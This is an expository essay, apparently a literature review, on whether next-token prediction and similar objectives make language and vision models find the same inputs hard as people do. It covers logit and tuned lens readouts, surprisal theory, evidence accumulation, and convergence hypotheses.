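# Do general training objectives give AI models human-like processing? Why people and models find the same inputs hard

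## The claim and what is needed to follow it

Human-like processing in an AI model means that the model reaches its answers in a way comparable to how people reach theirs, and has trouble with the inputs that trouble people. Giving the same answers as people is not enough. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is far more famous and comes to mind first, so people have to set it aside to answer correctly. Something similar happens in some language models on questions of this kind. A language model computes its answer in a series of steps called layers. When the state of one of these models is decoded partway through, Chicago is more probable than Springfield, and the order reverses only in the last layers.

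Developers trained these models to predict text, not to recall capitals the way people do. In *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) hypothesised more generally from results like this one that processing in models and in people "may be facilitated or impeded by similar properties of an input stimulus", and that this likeness seems to have emerged through general-purpose objectives such as predicting the next token or recognising images. They call their evidence suggestive. The abstract of the conference version, *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, includes the result about competing wrong answers but does not mention objectives.

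The hypothesis contains three claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

The weakest claim is that difficulty is correlated, meaning that the inputs a model resolves late, or with little confidence, tend to be the ones on which people are slow or wrong. Testing this requires only a measure of difficulty from the model and one from people, on the same items. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) provides a clear example outside language. When people had to pick out the odd object, their response times rose by about 31 milliseconds for each additional layer that a 24-layer vision model needed to reach a stable correct answer.

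A correlation like that can arise without a common cause. Suppose people read long words slowly because there is more to look at, and a model resolves rare words late because its training text held few examples of them. Long words tend to be rare, so the two kinds of difficulty would be correlated even though no single property caused both. Supporting the claim that shared input properties cause the correlation therefore requires experiments that change one property and hold the rest as steady as possible. For example, one could compare Illinois, whose best-known city is not its capital, with a state whose best-known city is. One could also compare "whale", which is easily miscategorized as a fish, with "salmon", which is a fish.

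A further claim is that the general objective produced the likeness. Finished models cannot settle this, however many of them correlate with people, because each combines an architecture, training data and an objective. An untrained control (the same network with its initial random weights) removes part of the ambiguity. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, found that people read words more slowly when a model resolves them late, even compared with words to which the model ultimately assigns the same probability. Their untrained networks showed no such effect, so the architecture alone does not seem to account for it. But an untrained network lacks every effect of training, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of learning next-token prediction from that of learning some other task. To do that, researchers have to train networks that differ in their objective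 and as little else as possible. Hu and colleagues instead used models that others had already trained.

### Layers, forward passes and objectives

The models in question are mostly transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and every layer then computes a change to that vector and adds it on. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

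$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector on its way into layer $\ell$, usually called the hidden state, and $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ is what the layer adds. A layer can also draw on the vectors of earlier tokens, which is how "Illinois" affects what the model predicts several words later. After the last layer the network converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run of an input through all the layers, from first to last, is a forward pass. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens; the largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers.

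Each layer's computation depends on its weights, which start out random. Training adjusts them a little at a time to improve one quantity, the training objective. In next-token prediction, that quantity is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next in a text. In image classification, it is the probability the model gives to a picture's correct label, such as "chair" or "dog", out of a fixed set of labels. Neither objective includes how long people take over an input or how often they get it wrong, so a similarity in what people and models find hard would be interesting because it would have to be a by-product of training.

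Next-token prediction is nevertheless closely connected to surprisal, a measure that psycholinguists use. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the context, so unlikely words have high surprisal. It is also exactly what the word contributes to the loss that training reduces. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) uses surprisal as the model's counterpart of human reading time, following many earlier studies in which people took longer to read less predictable words. But surprisal is calculated from the model's final output, and the hypothesis of Hu and colleagues is about the processing that leads to that output, so testing it requires examining the model's internal computations.

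### Reading a prediction from the middle of the network

Normally the network converts only its last hidden state into probabilities. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the same conversion to an earlier one:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

The calculation takes the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and rescales it the way the network rescales its last hidden state (Norm). It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The calculation skips all the layers after $\ell$. When $\ell$ is the last layer, the result is the model's actual output.

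Hu and colleagues gave the models the words "The capital of Illinois is" and compared the log probabilities of Springfield and Chicago at each layer, using the first token of each name. The prediction depth is the layer from which such a readout's answer no longer changes, though individual studies use their own names and variants. An equivalent readout for image models uses the network's final classification step in place of the unembedding matrix. Hu and colleagues caution that training puts less pressure on image transformers to build up the decision gradually in one running vector.

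In layer readouts, early layers usually rank frequent tokens highest, and later layers replace them with tokens that fit the context (*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, 2025). Function words such as "the" tend to settle early, before content words and recalled facts.

The logit lens has a known weakness. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it assumes that a hidden state in the middle of the network is already in the format that the output step expects. Often it is not. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 and badly on several other models. In BLOOM and in a small OPT model, the top-ranked token at more than half of the layers was often the *input* token, which is no prediction at all. In a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters the lens was also biased, consistently giving some tokens too much probability and others too little, by around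 4 to 5 bits at most layers. (For scale, they put the corresponding gap between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model at 0.0068 bits.)

Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a learned correction for each layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ translate the hidden state at layer $\ell$ into the format of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues left the model unchanged and fitted only these translators, so that the readout at each layer came as close as possible to the model's own final distribution. If they had fitted the translators to the true next token, the lens might have learned things that the model had not, and its readouts would then have partly reflected the lens instead of the model. They also checked whether the lens relies on the same features as the model by removing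 from the hidden states the directions that most influenced the lens's output. Removing them also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output.

Even a good readout shows only part of the computation. *PatchLens* (2026) explains for non-experts that a token ranked first at layer 10 may lose its place later, and that the model may depend on information that never appears as a top-ranked token. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives an example that complicates the Illinois case, since it also concerns capitals. Adding a vector to a Llama model's hidden states made the model name countries' capitals with an accuracy of 0.88, yet the logit lens and the tuned lens each scored only 0.056 on the same task. Usable information can evidently be present in a form that neither lens decodes. So when Springfield appears late in a readout, the model may have retrieved it late or had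 it earlier in some other form, and the readout alone cannot distinguish the two.

### What researchers measure in people

The human measures are just as indirect. Accuracy is the share of people who get an item right, and response time is how long they take to answer after seeing the question. Both describe the end of the process, but researchers can also record some of the hesitation before it, for example by counting how often people press backspace when they type their answers.

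Mouse paths serve the same purpose for choices between two options. A participant sees "whale" and moves the cursor to "mammal" or "fish". If the path curves towards "fish" before ending at "mammal", the participant was presumably partly drawn to the wrong answer. The usual measures are how far the path strays from a straight line, the area between the path and that line, and how often the cursor changes horizontal direction.

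For reading, the items are single words in running text, and there are several ways to time them. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, use four measures:

- In self-paced reading, people press a button to reveal each next word, and the time between presses is the reading time.
- First-pass gaze duration comes from an eye tracker. It is the time from when the eyes first land on a word until they move to another, typically around 200 milliseconds.
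- In the Maze task, people choose the plausible continuation of a sentence from two candidates, again and again, and the experimenter times each choice.
- The N400 is a negative swing in the brain's electrical potential that electrodes on the scalp pick up. It peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and researchers associate it with fitting the word's meaning into the context.

These measures do not all capture the same thing. The eyes usually move on before the N400 peaks, so gaze duration may miss difficulty that the N400 reflects. In self-paced reading and eye tracking, some of the slowdown from a hard word appears on the words after it. The Maze task reduces this delay because people have to process each word before they can go on.

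Studies often average such measures over many participants. An intermediate average response time could come from everyone hesitating a little, or from some people knowing the answer at once and others struggling. This raises the question of whether a forward pass is more like one person's processing or like an aggregate over a population. Hu and colleagues leave that question open.

### Why layers are a stand-in for time

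A person can spend longer on a hard question, but a transformer can't do so within a forward pass, because every input goes through every layer. GPT-2 small applies all 12 layers to a token whether its prediction settles at layer 3 or keeps changing until the end. A model that writes out its reasoning does spend more computation on some questions, but it does so by running more forward passes. Prediction depth therefore doesn't measure how long the model takes. The 31 milliseconds per layer in the study of odd objects is the slope of a line fitted to human response times, not the time the model takes to run a layer.

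There are still reasons to make this substitution. Layers run in a fixed order and each works on the results of the one before, so a late layer can depend on an early one but not the reverse. Engineers also use "early exit" methods, which save computation by stopping the forward pass once an intermediate prediction seems good enough. Prediction depth can therefore be read as a rough estimate of how much computation an input would have needed with early exit, which is a more natural counterpart to human effort than the running time of the full network. Hu and colleagues compare summaries of the whole course across layers, rather than matching particular layers with particular moments in a person's thinking.

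Kuribayashi and colleagues come closer to treating layer depth as processing time. In their data, surprisal from earlier layers generally fits fast measures such as gaze duration better, while surprisal from later layers better fits the slower N400 and Maze measures. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) suggests that this pattern may instead reflect how much context each layer encodes. It cites a follow-up in which shallow layers did better on ordinary text and deep layers did better on syntactically difficult constructions. The amount of context a reader needs explains this result more easily than a correspondence between layers and processing time does.

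Some architectures have an internal quantity that resembles a duration. Mamba is a language model that carries a running memory from word to word, and each of its layers uses the input to set a timestep for every memory update. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026) reports that the timestep for a word predicts how long people read it, even after controlling for GPT-2 surprisal. A standard transformer has no such variable, so researchers have to construct a measure of time from its layers.

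## How a general objective could produce human-like processing

Developers train language models to predict text that people wrote, mostly for other people to read. Predicting this text well requires expectations that partly match a reader's, which explains why a model and a person could find the same words surprising. The argument that they also arrive at answers in similar ways is weaker.

### From the training loss to the effort of reading

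The loss for a single word is the word's surprisal under the model. Let $p$ be the true probabilities of the next word in some context, and $q$ the probabilities that the model gives. Over many occurrences of the context, the average loss is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_w p(w)\log q(w) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)}_{\text{entropy of the text}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}}_{\text{divergence of the model}}$$

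The entropy measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are the true ones. Suppose a context continues with one word three quarters of the time and with another word otherwise. The entropy is then about 0.81 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, of which training can still remove about 0.19 bits.

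Training only approaches this minimum. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, 2026) shows that, with enough text, the best-fitting model in a given family converges on the member of that family closest to the distribution the text comes from. But the usual training methods are not guaranteed to find the best-fitting model.

Surprisal theory uses the same probabilities to predict how hard people find each word. It holds that a word's difficulty increases linearly with its surprisal. A word with probability 1/2 has 1 bit of surprisal, and a word with probability 1/64 has 6 bits. If each bit added 4 milliseconds to reading time (an invented figure), the less likely word would take 20 milliseconds longer to read, other things being equal.

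Two papers offer reasons why effort should follow the logarithm of a probability. At any point in a sentence, several grammatical structures are compatible with the words so far, and each new word rules some of them out. *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) defines cognitive load in terms of the total probability of the structures that a word rules out. *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2007) describes difficulty as the work of redistributing resources among the possible interpretations, and proves that this amounts to the same quantity.

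The proof is short. Let $m$ stand for a possible meaning of the sentence, $w_t$ for the new word and $w_{<t}$ for the words before it. The change in a reader's beliefs is the divergence between the probabilities of the meanings after the word and before it:

$$\sum_m p(m\mid w_{<t},w_t)\,\log\frac{p(m\mid w_{<t},w_t)}{p(m\mid w_{<t})} \;=\; \log\frac{1}{p(w_t\mid w_{<t})}$$

The new word rules out the meanings it contradicts. By Bayes' rule, the probability of every remaining meaning goes up by the same factor, $1/p(w_t\mid w_{<t})$, so the average of the logarithms is the logarithm of that factor, which is the word's surprisal. If four meanings are equally likely and a word fits two of them, the probability of each of those two doubles and the change is 1 bit. If 64 meanings are equally likely and the word fits only one, the change is 6 bits.

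The equality depends on the assumption that only one sequence of words can express each meaning, as *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* (2024) explains. Real languages have paraphrases, so the assumption is at best an approximation.

Surprisal also underpredicts how hard people find "garden-path" sentences, which mislead the reader about their structure. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people take "raced" as the main verb and have to revise the whole structure at "fell". *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) attributes the underprediction to the way surprisal reduces every change in belief, syntactic or otherwise, to one number about the next word.

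*Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) treats surprisal theory as a linking hypothesis, a rule that connects a property of the input with an amount of effort, and asks how far it has helped explain the mechanisms behind that effort. The theory doesn't describe the steps of processing, although its two derivations make some assumptions about mechanism. According to *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026), Hale's interpretation assumes a reader who pursues all the grammatical structures in parallel, and Levy's assumes a specific way of reallocating resources. A model trained on next-token prediction could match surprisal perfectly without doing either.

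Cotterell's more basic objection is that surprisal theory on its own is compatible with any pattern of difficulty. Suppose only two words can come next, and people find them difficult to degree 1 and degree 3. If we set each word's probability in proportion to $e^{-\text{difficulty}}$, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the surprisals (in natural logarithms) are about 0.13 and 2.13. The surprisals differ by exactly 2, as the difficulties do. The same construction works for every context, so there is always some language model whose surprisal fits the data. The theory therefore makes predictions only if researchers choose the language model for reasons other than its fit to those data.

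Next-token prediction selects the model that best fits a corpus, without using any data on reading. If this objective produces human-like processing, models closer to the distribution of the corpus should predict human difficulty better. They did up to a certain size, beyond which the models that predict text better fit reading times worse. Cotterell notes that one could still defend the link by arguing that even the largest models are not close to the true distribution, or that researchers have used the wrong corpus. A model fitted to the *Wall Street Journal* converges on different probabilities from one fitted to Reddit, and perhaps neither corpus is what a typical reader has learned from.

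### Two learners of one environment

Rational analysis, an approach the psychologist John Anderson set out in 1990, gives a reason to think that a person's expectations should resemble the statistics of a corpus. The researcher starts with the problem the mind has to solve and the environment it works in, rather than with the mind's mechanisms, then works out the best solution and predicts that people will come close to it. A reader who anticipates words well understands faster, so a lifetime of reading and listening should bring a reader's expectations close to the real frequencies of words in context.

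If that is right, a person's expectations and a model's probabilities are similar because both are close to the statistics of the language. This similarity requires no contact between them, and it arises even though the person learned through conversation and the model through gradient descent.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) traces the idea that a system is shaped by the function it performs back through several decades of cognitive science. It concludes that understanding one system can help us understand another with the same goal. The paper also cites research in which a highly targeted training objective overrode a model's built-in tendencies and made one type of system behave like another. But the paper uses the idea partly to avoid treating language models as if they were people. People do more with language than predict text, and by the same reasoning, they should differ from models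 where their goals differ.

The argument also weakens when either learner is far from the optimum. People, for instance, forget earlier words. In "The cat that the dog that the man owned chased ran away", the three nouns need three verbs. A reader who has forgotten one noun no longer expects the third verb, while a transformer can still access every earlier token. Futrell, Gibson and Levy (2020), in *Lossy-Context Surprisal*, therefore calculate surprisal from a degraded memory of the context rather than the full context. In a later version that Cotterell describes, the memory keeps whatever minimises expected surprisal within a fixed memory limit. Three experiments on sentences with such nested clauses confirmed its predictions, which differ sharply from those of ordinary surprisal.

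Models can be limited too. A small model may miss regularities that every adult knows. A large one has been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it may find rare names predictable that would surprise most readers. When people and models are both limited, they will agree where their limits happen to produce the same errors, for instance if both fall back on common words. That agreement wouldn't show that either had found the best solution. Researchers can also build a human limit into the network. Cotterell mentions a language model with a single attention head (the component that retrieves information from earlier words), whose restricted retrieval reproduces some of the interference that people experience between similar words. In that model, the architecture contributes to the likeness as well as the objective.

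A defender of the argument could reply that people are optimal within their limits. Cotterell accepts this reply only if the defender specifies those limits in advance. Otherwise, the defender could explain any mismatch by adding a limit afterward, and the theory would again fit any result.

The argument concerns uncertainty that is really in the environment, so even with both learners at the optimum, it wouldn't cover the cases that the hypothesis started from. The capitals of Illinois and France are both settled facts. An ideal predictor would choose Springfield over Chicago with near certainty, just as it would choose Paris for France, so its output would give no reason for Illinois to be harder. Similarly, a classifier at the minimum of its loss would give a chair the right label with a probability close to one, even in a blurred or unusual photograph. People nevertheless take longer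 over some of these items than others. Explaining why models would find the same ones hard requires looking at how the network computes the answer.

### Hard tasks and few solutions

Neuroscientists use goal-driven modelling, which Daniel Yamins and James DiCarlo described in 2016, to test whether training a network on a task makes its internal activity resemble the brain's. They choose a task that a part of the brain plausibly has to solve, such as recognising objects, and train a network on that task alone. Without training it further, they test how well its internal activity predicts brain recordings, usually after fitting a linear mapping on a small part of the data. Any match beyond what the mapping can produce must come from the architecture, the training data or the task. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) report that across vision, hearing and language, networks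 that do better on their task tend to match the brain better. They also report that untrained networks often match the brain substantially better than chance, though usually less well than trained ones.

Rosa Cao and Yamins proposed explaining such matches with the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Almost any network can learn to tell a circle from a square on a grey background, and two networks that do so may have little in common. Recognising a thousand kinds of object in cluttered photographs constrains the solution much more, so a network and a brain that both succeed are more likely to do it in similar ways.

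Stated this generally, the principle is hard to deny. If a "harder" task means one that fewer networks can solve, it is true by definition. The principle is interesting only if real tasks are hard enough to force similar *internal* processing, and Yamins and Nayebi try to establish this mathematically.

They distinguish two degrees of similarity. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear mapping plus a constant converts the activity of one into the activity of the other. They are strongly aligned if the individual units match one to one, apart from a rescaling. In general, weak alignment does not imply strong alignment. But each layer also applies a nonlinear function to every unit separately (for example, it sets negative values to zero), and if the units of two networks do not match, their activities come apart at this point. So when two networks are weakly aligned both before and after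 such a step, the units on which the task depends must match. If the task requires at least $m$ of the $d$ units in a layer, then

$$\text{share of matched units} \;\geq\; \frac{m}{d}$$

With 600 required units out of 800, at least three quarters of the units have a counterpart in the other network.

A second result is that if two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer, then under certain conditions they are also aligned at the layer before it. The same argument repeats back to the early layers. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. It is the most relevant theorem available on human-like processing because it derives agreement in the middle of the networks from agreement at the end.

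The conditions are demanding, however. The networks must be minimal, which roughly means that no layer contains redundant units, and their weights must avoid certain exceptional combinations. Randomly chosen weights would certainly avoid these, but training does not choose weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it could favour the exceptions. They argue that large language models may have less redundancy than their size suggests, since the loss on new text keeps falling as the models, their training data and their computing power grow together. They have not measured this redundancy, and for the brain they only speculate that saving energy would favour minimal solutions.

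Real networks also agree only approximately at the output, and the approximate version of the theorem allows the disagreement to grow by some constant factor with each layer further back. Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate these constants. If each were 2, a small disagreement at the output could be about a thousand times larger ten layers earlier, and the theorem would guarantee very little there.

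There is some evidence that harder tasks make processing unfold in more similar ways. Yamins and Nayebi cite research on recurrent networks, which process an input over successive time steps. When the task was harder, networks that started from different random weights developed more similar patterns of activity over time, even though their weights became more different. But these networks all had the same task, whereas a person and a language model share a task only in part. The related Platonic representation hypothesis, which concerns networks trained on different tasks, predicts a weaker similarity.

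### Why a harder question would settle in a later layer

Even if training leads to something like the human solution, we still need to explain why Springfield should take more layers to emerge than Paris. Part of the explanation is that early layers have little information about the context. At the start of the forward pass, the hidden state at the last position of "The capital of Illinois is" depends only on the word "is" and its place in the sentence. A readout there can reflect how common each word is and how often it follows "is", but nothing about Illinois. Later layers have to bring in "capital" and "Illinois" from the earlier positions and combine them. Word frequency is therefore available before evidence from the context, and it favors Chicago, which texts mention far more often than Springfield.

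We can follow this through the layers using the log-odds, meaning the log probability of the right city minus that of the wrong one. The numbers in this example are invented. Illinois starts at −2, which makes Chicago about 7.4 times as probable as Springfield. France starts at +2, because Paris is both the capital and far better known than Marseille. In both cases, each layer adds 0.8 of evidence from the context.

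| | Start | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springfield against Chicago | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Paris against Marseille | +2.0 | +2.8 | +3.6 | +4.4 | +5.2 |

Springfield takes the lead at layer 3, so its prediction depth is 3. Paris leads from the beginning, and its readout never falls below zero. In this example, the model retrieves both capitals equally well, and the competing answer causes the whole difference.

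A model can also decide late because it has only weak evidence for the right answer. If the question is about a place that the training text seldom mentions, the right answer may start only slightly behind, at −0.5, but gain just 0.1 per layer. It then takes the lead at layer 6, later than Springfield did, even though no competing answer was ever strong. Prediction depth alone can't distinguish weak evidence from strong competition, and people could be slow for either reason too.

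Psychologists explain human response times with a similar calculation. In evidence-accumulation models, the best known of which is the drift-diffusion model, evidence for one option over another builds up in small, noisy steps until the total reaches an upper or lower threshold. The person then gives the answer for that threshold, and the number of steps determines the decision time. If each step is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new evidence is under one option than under the other, the running total is a log-odds, and the starting point represents how likely the person thought each option was beforehand.

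If the thresholds are at +3 and −3 and the other numbers stay the same, a person starting at −2 needs to gain 5 units to answer "Springfield", which takes a little over six steps at an average of 0.8 per step. From +2, "Paris" is only 1 unit away and takes a little over one step. The start at −2 is also only 1 unit above the lower threshold, so a few unlucky early steps produce the answer "Chicago". Starting at −2 therefore makes people both slower on Illinois and more likely to get it wrong, as the hypothesis requires.

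The two calculations end differently. A person can stop as soon as the evidence reaches a threshold, and someone in a hurry can lower the threshold and accept more errors. An ordinary forward pass has no threshold and no random noise between the layers, and it always uses every layer. The network errs when the total is still negative after the last layer. With 12 layers that each add 0.1, the total for Illinois would rise from −2 to −0.8, and the model would answer "Chicago" no matter how long anyone waited. This error comes from too little evidence per layer, not from stopping too early as people's errors do in the accumulation model. Early exit would make the two calculations more alike by adding a stopping rule to the network.

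Steady steps of 0.8 are a simplification, and some real models don't follow even the general pattern. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, the smallest GPT-2 model assigned more probability to the famous wrong city throughout, and the largest Llama 3.1 model assigned more to the capital throughout. A mid-sized OLMo-2 model with 13 billion parameters switched from the wrong city to the capital partway through. All three learned by next-token prediction, so the objective alone doesn't determine which pattern a model follows.

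### What the loss leaves open

The models can differ like this because training applies the loss only to the final output. Suppose two 12-layer networks both start with log-odds of −2 for Springfield. One adds 0.8 at every layer, while the other adds nothing until the last layer, where it adds 9.6. Both end at +7.6. If their outputs are the same, their loss is too, so the loss doesn't favor either network. Yet the prediction depth is 3 in the first network and 12 in the second.

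The psychologist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level) from the representations and procedures it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level). As Kuribayashi and colleagues explain, surprisal theory belongs to the computational level. Cross-entropy and rational analysis do too, since they specify which probabilities a good predictor arrives at. The claim that a model has human-like processing is about the algorithmic level, and many algorithms can produce the same probabilities.

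Residual connections, through which each layer adds its result to the hidden state, narrow the gap somewhat. Because of them, the last hidden state is a sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

The log-odds of Springfield against Chicago depend on how far this sum points towards Springfield's column in the unembedding matrix and away from Chicago's. Apart from the rescaling before the output step, each layer therefore adds a definite amount to the log-odds or subtracts it, as in an accumulation of evidence. The sum also gives every layer a direct route to the output. If a layer adds something useful in the output's format, the final prediction improves even if later layers do nothing with it, so training can reinforce such additions. In a network without these direct routes, every contribution would have to pass through all the later layers, and there would be less reason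 for intermediate states to resemble predictions.

But the sum allows gradual accumulation without guaranteeing it. A layer can also write in a format that a later layer has to translate, or add something that a later layer cancels. Belrose and colleagues had difficulty using the logit lens on BLOOM and OPT, which suggests that in some models much of the translation happens only in late layers.

The zippering theorem narrows the gap but does not close it for transformers. It rules out some of the strangest possibilities. For example, one could insert two layers into a network, one that scrambles the hidden state and a second that restores it. The output would be the same, but a readout between the two layers would be meaningless. Yamins and Nayebi prove that minimal networks either cannot contain such pairs or contain them only for exceptional weights. For transformers, however, the theorem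 guarantees only weak alignment of the running hidden state. Two networks can still differ by a linear change of format, which is enough to give them different logit-lens readouts.

People and models also differ in what they gain from deciding early. A person who answers an easy question quickly can move on to something else, so learning and evolution have presumably favoured fast decisions where accuracy permits. A language model gains nothing in training by settling an easy token at layer 3 instead of layer 12, because the loss is the same. If easy inputs still settle early, the likelier reason is that they require fewer steps, or that residual connections favour early contributions. Engineers who want early decisions can train a network with an additional loss at intermediate layers, so it must predict well from each one. The GPT-2 and Llama models in these comparisons were trained with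 a loss only on their final output.

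## Other explanations of the same likeness

A network can predict the next token or classify an image in many ways, so if people and models find the same inputs hard, something other than the training objective may be responsible. In most of the alternative explanations, the same properties of the input do slow both people and models, but this likeness has a different source. The exception is that the correlation may be an artefact of how researchers measure it, in which case there may be no likeness in processing to explain.

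### Convergence on the structure of the world

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives and kinds of data are converging on the same way of representing the world. It treats photographs and sentences as two projections of the same underlying events. A model that predicts either kind of data well enough has to capture the statistics of those events, so vision models and language models should develop similar representations. Brains face the same problem, so their representations should come to resemble those of the models.

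A representation here is the vector that a network computes for an input, and two networks are aligned if inputs with similar vectors in one also have similar vectors in the other. To measure this, Huh and colleagues list each item's nearest neighbours in both networks and calculate the share that the two lists have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more aligned with each other. In a comparison using Wikipedia pictures and their captions, language models that predicted text better were also more aligned with vision models.

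That alignment reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. With lists of ten neighbours, this means that fewer than two are the same. Two unrelated networks would share only about one neighbour in a hundred if there were a thousand items, so the similarity is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference.

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons why networks' representations converge. Each additional task rules out some representations, which is the contravariance principle applied to many tasks at once. Larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best solution. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with network size.

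They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations $a$ and $b$ occurred close together or were drawn at random. At the optimum, the inner product of their vectors is

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)} + c$$

where $P$ refers to how often observations occur together and $c$ is a constant. If umbrellas appear in 2% of all scenes but in 40% of scenes near rain, the ratio is 20 and its logarithm is about 3. Now suppose that every event has exactly one word and exactly one image. The words then occur together exactly as often as the images do, so a network trained on words and a network trained on images learn the same inner products, up to the constant.

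Real observations don't correspond one-to-one with events. A photograph can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no caption describes everything in a picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that alignment is limited by how much information the two kinds of data share. In their test, more detailed captions aligned better with the pictures.

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, explain convergence through changing conditions instead. A network that recognises cows by the green pasture around them does well until it sees cows on beaches, and it then needs extra bits to encode each such exception. As conditions vary more, these extra bits add up, and representations that work under all conditions need fewer bits overall. They also describe the rival view that shared image statistics, shared tasks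 and similar architectures are enough to explain the match between brains and models. To decide between the two, they propose varying how conditions change for the network while holding the data and architecture fixed. If the rival view is right, accuracy on the original task should account for most of the match with the brain.

If either version of convergence is right, the choice of objective matters less than the general-objective hypothesis implies, because any sufficiently general objective would produce the same representations. But neither version covers how many layers a network needs to reach those representations, so neither explains on its own why Springfield should emerge in a later layer than Paris.

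Researchers also disagree about what the measured alignment means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but argues that the models and their capacity probably don't fully explain it, because a representation depends on the test inputs as well as the network. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations, whose number grows with the space of possible correlations.

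### Overlapping constraints

Biologists use the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can sense and that matters to it. Bees, for instance, see ultraviolet light but not red. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to neural networks. They argue that systems align only as far as they developed under similar constraints. For an animal, these include its senses, body, goals and energy supply. For a network, they are mainly its architecture, training data and objective. A network trained to recognise dog breeds detects different features from one trained to find tumours, and neither has a better model of the world.

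The training objective may be only one of several constraints that make models human-like, and not necessarily the most important. Current vision models learn from photographs that people took of human surroundings, and often from categories that people named. Their architectures also borrow from the visual system. Bosch and colleagues therefore suspect that the studies reporting convergence have compared systems that were all human-like to begin with. Huh and colleagues raise a similar concern that researchers in their own field often try to build systems that mimic people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

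The clearest disagreement is about how to interpret the remaining differences. Huh and colleagues describe competent models as all alike and weak models as each weak in its own way. This suggests that a model that differs from people has simply not converged yet, and that its differences are noise. Bosch and colleagues object that the differences have too much structure for that:

- Species differ in ways that suit how they live, and they differ even when they evolved in overlapping environments. The similarity of their patterns of brain connectivity follows the evolutionary tree.
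- People differ systematically from one another as well. Some saw a widely shared photograph of a dress as blue and black and others as white and gold, and experience with reading or even with Pokémon can give rise to specialised brain regions.
- Most conventionally trained vision models rely on texture, while people rely more on shape. If each model fell short in its own way, so many of them should not err in the same direction.

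The texture example is the most relevant to AI, and it counts against the idea that all differences are noise. It is weaker evidence against convergence, because models that have all seen too few photographs, or photographs of the same limited kind, could fall short in the same way and still come closer to people with better training. Stronger evidence would be a difference that persists, or grows, as models and datasets get larger. Bosch and colleagues expect such differences. They think a bee with more brain capacity and more data would still not develop human representations, because its other constraints would stay the same.

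The Umwelt hypothesis has its own weakness, since it can accommodate almost any result. Researchers can attribute any likeness between a model and people to shared constraints, and any difference to a constraint they don't share. The hypothesis makes a prediction only when researchers name the relevant constraints before they measure the likeness, much as Cotterell demands that defenders of rational analysis specify human limits in advance. Bosch and colleagues propose a programme of this kind, in which researchers train networks with much more varied data, architectures and objectives to find where the alignment with people breaks down.

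The two positions partly overlap. Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems optimised for many tasks and accept that different senses may carry different information. Bosch and colleagues allow that some representations may be universal, such as those used to detect solid obstacles. The two groups disagree about how much of their representations different systems share, and whether adding data and capacity increases that amount.

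### Human habits in the data

Writers mention Chicago more often than Springfield, so a model trained on their text will too. Models may likewise pick up human difficulties from what people have written, photographed and labelled, and almost any method of learning from this material may lead to the same result.

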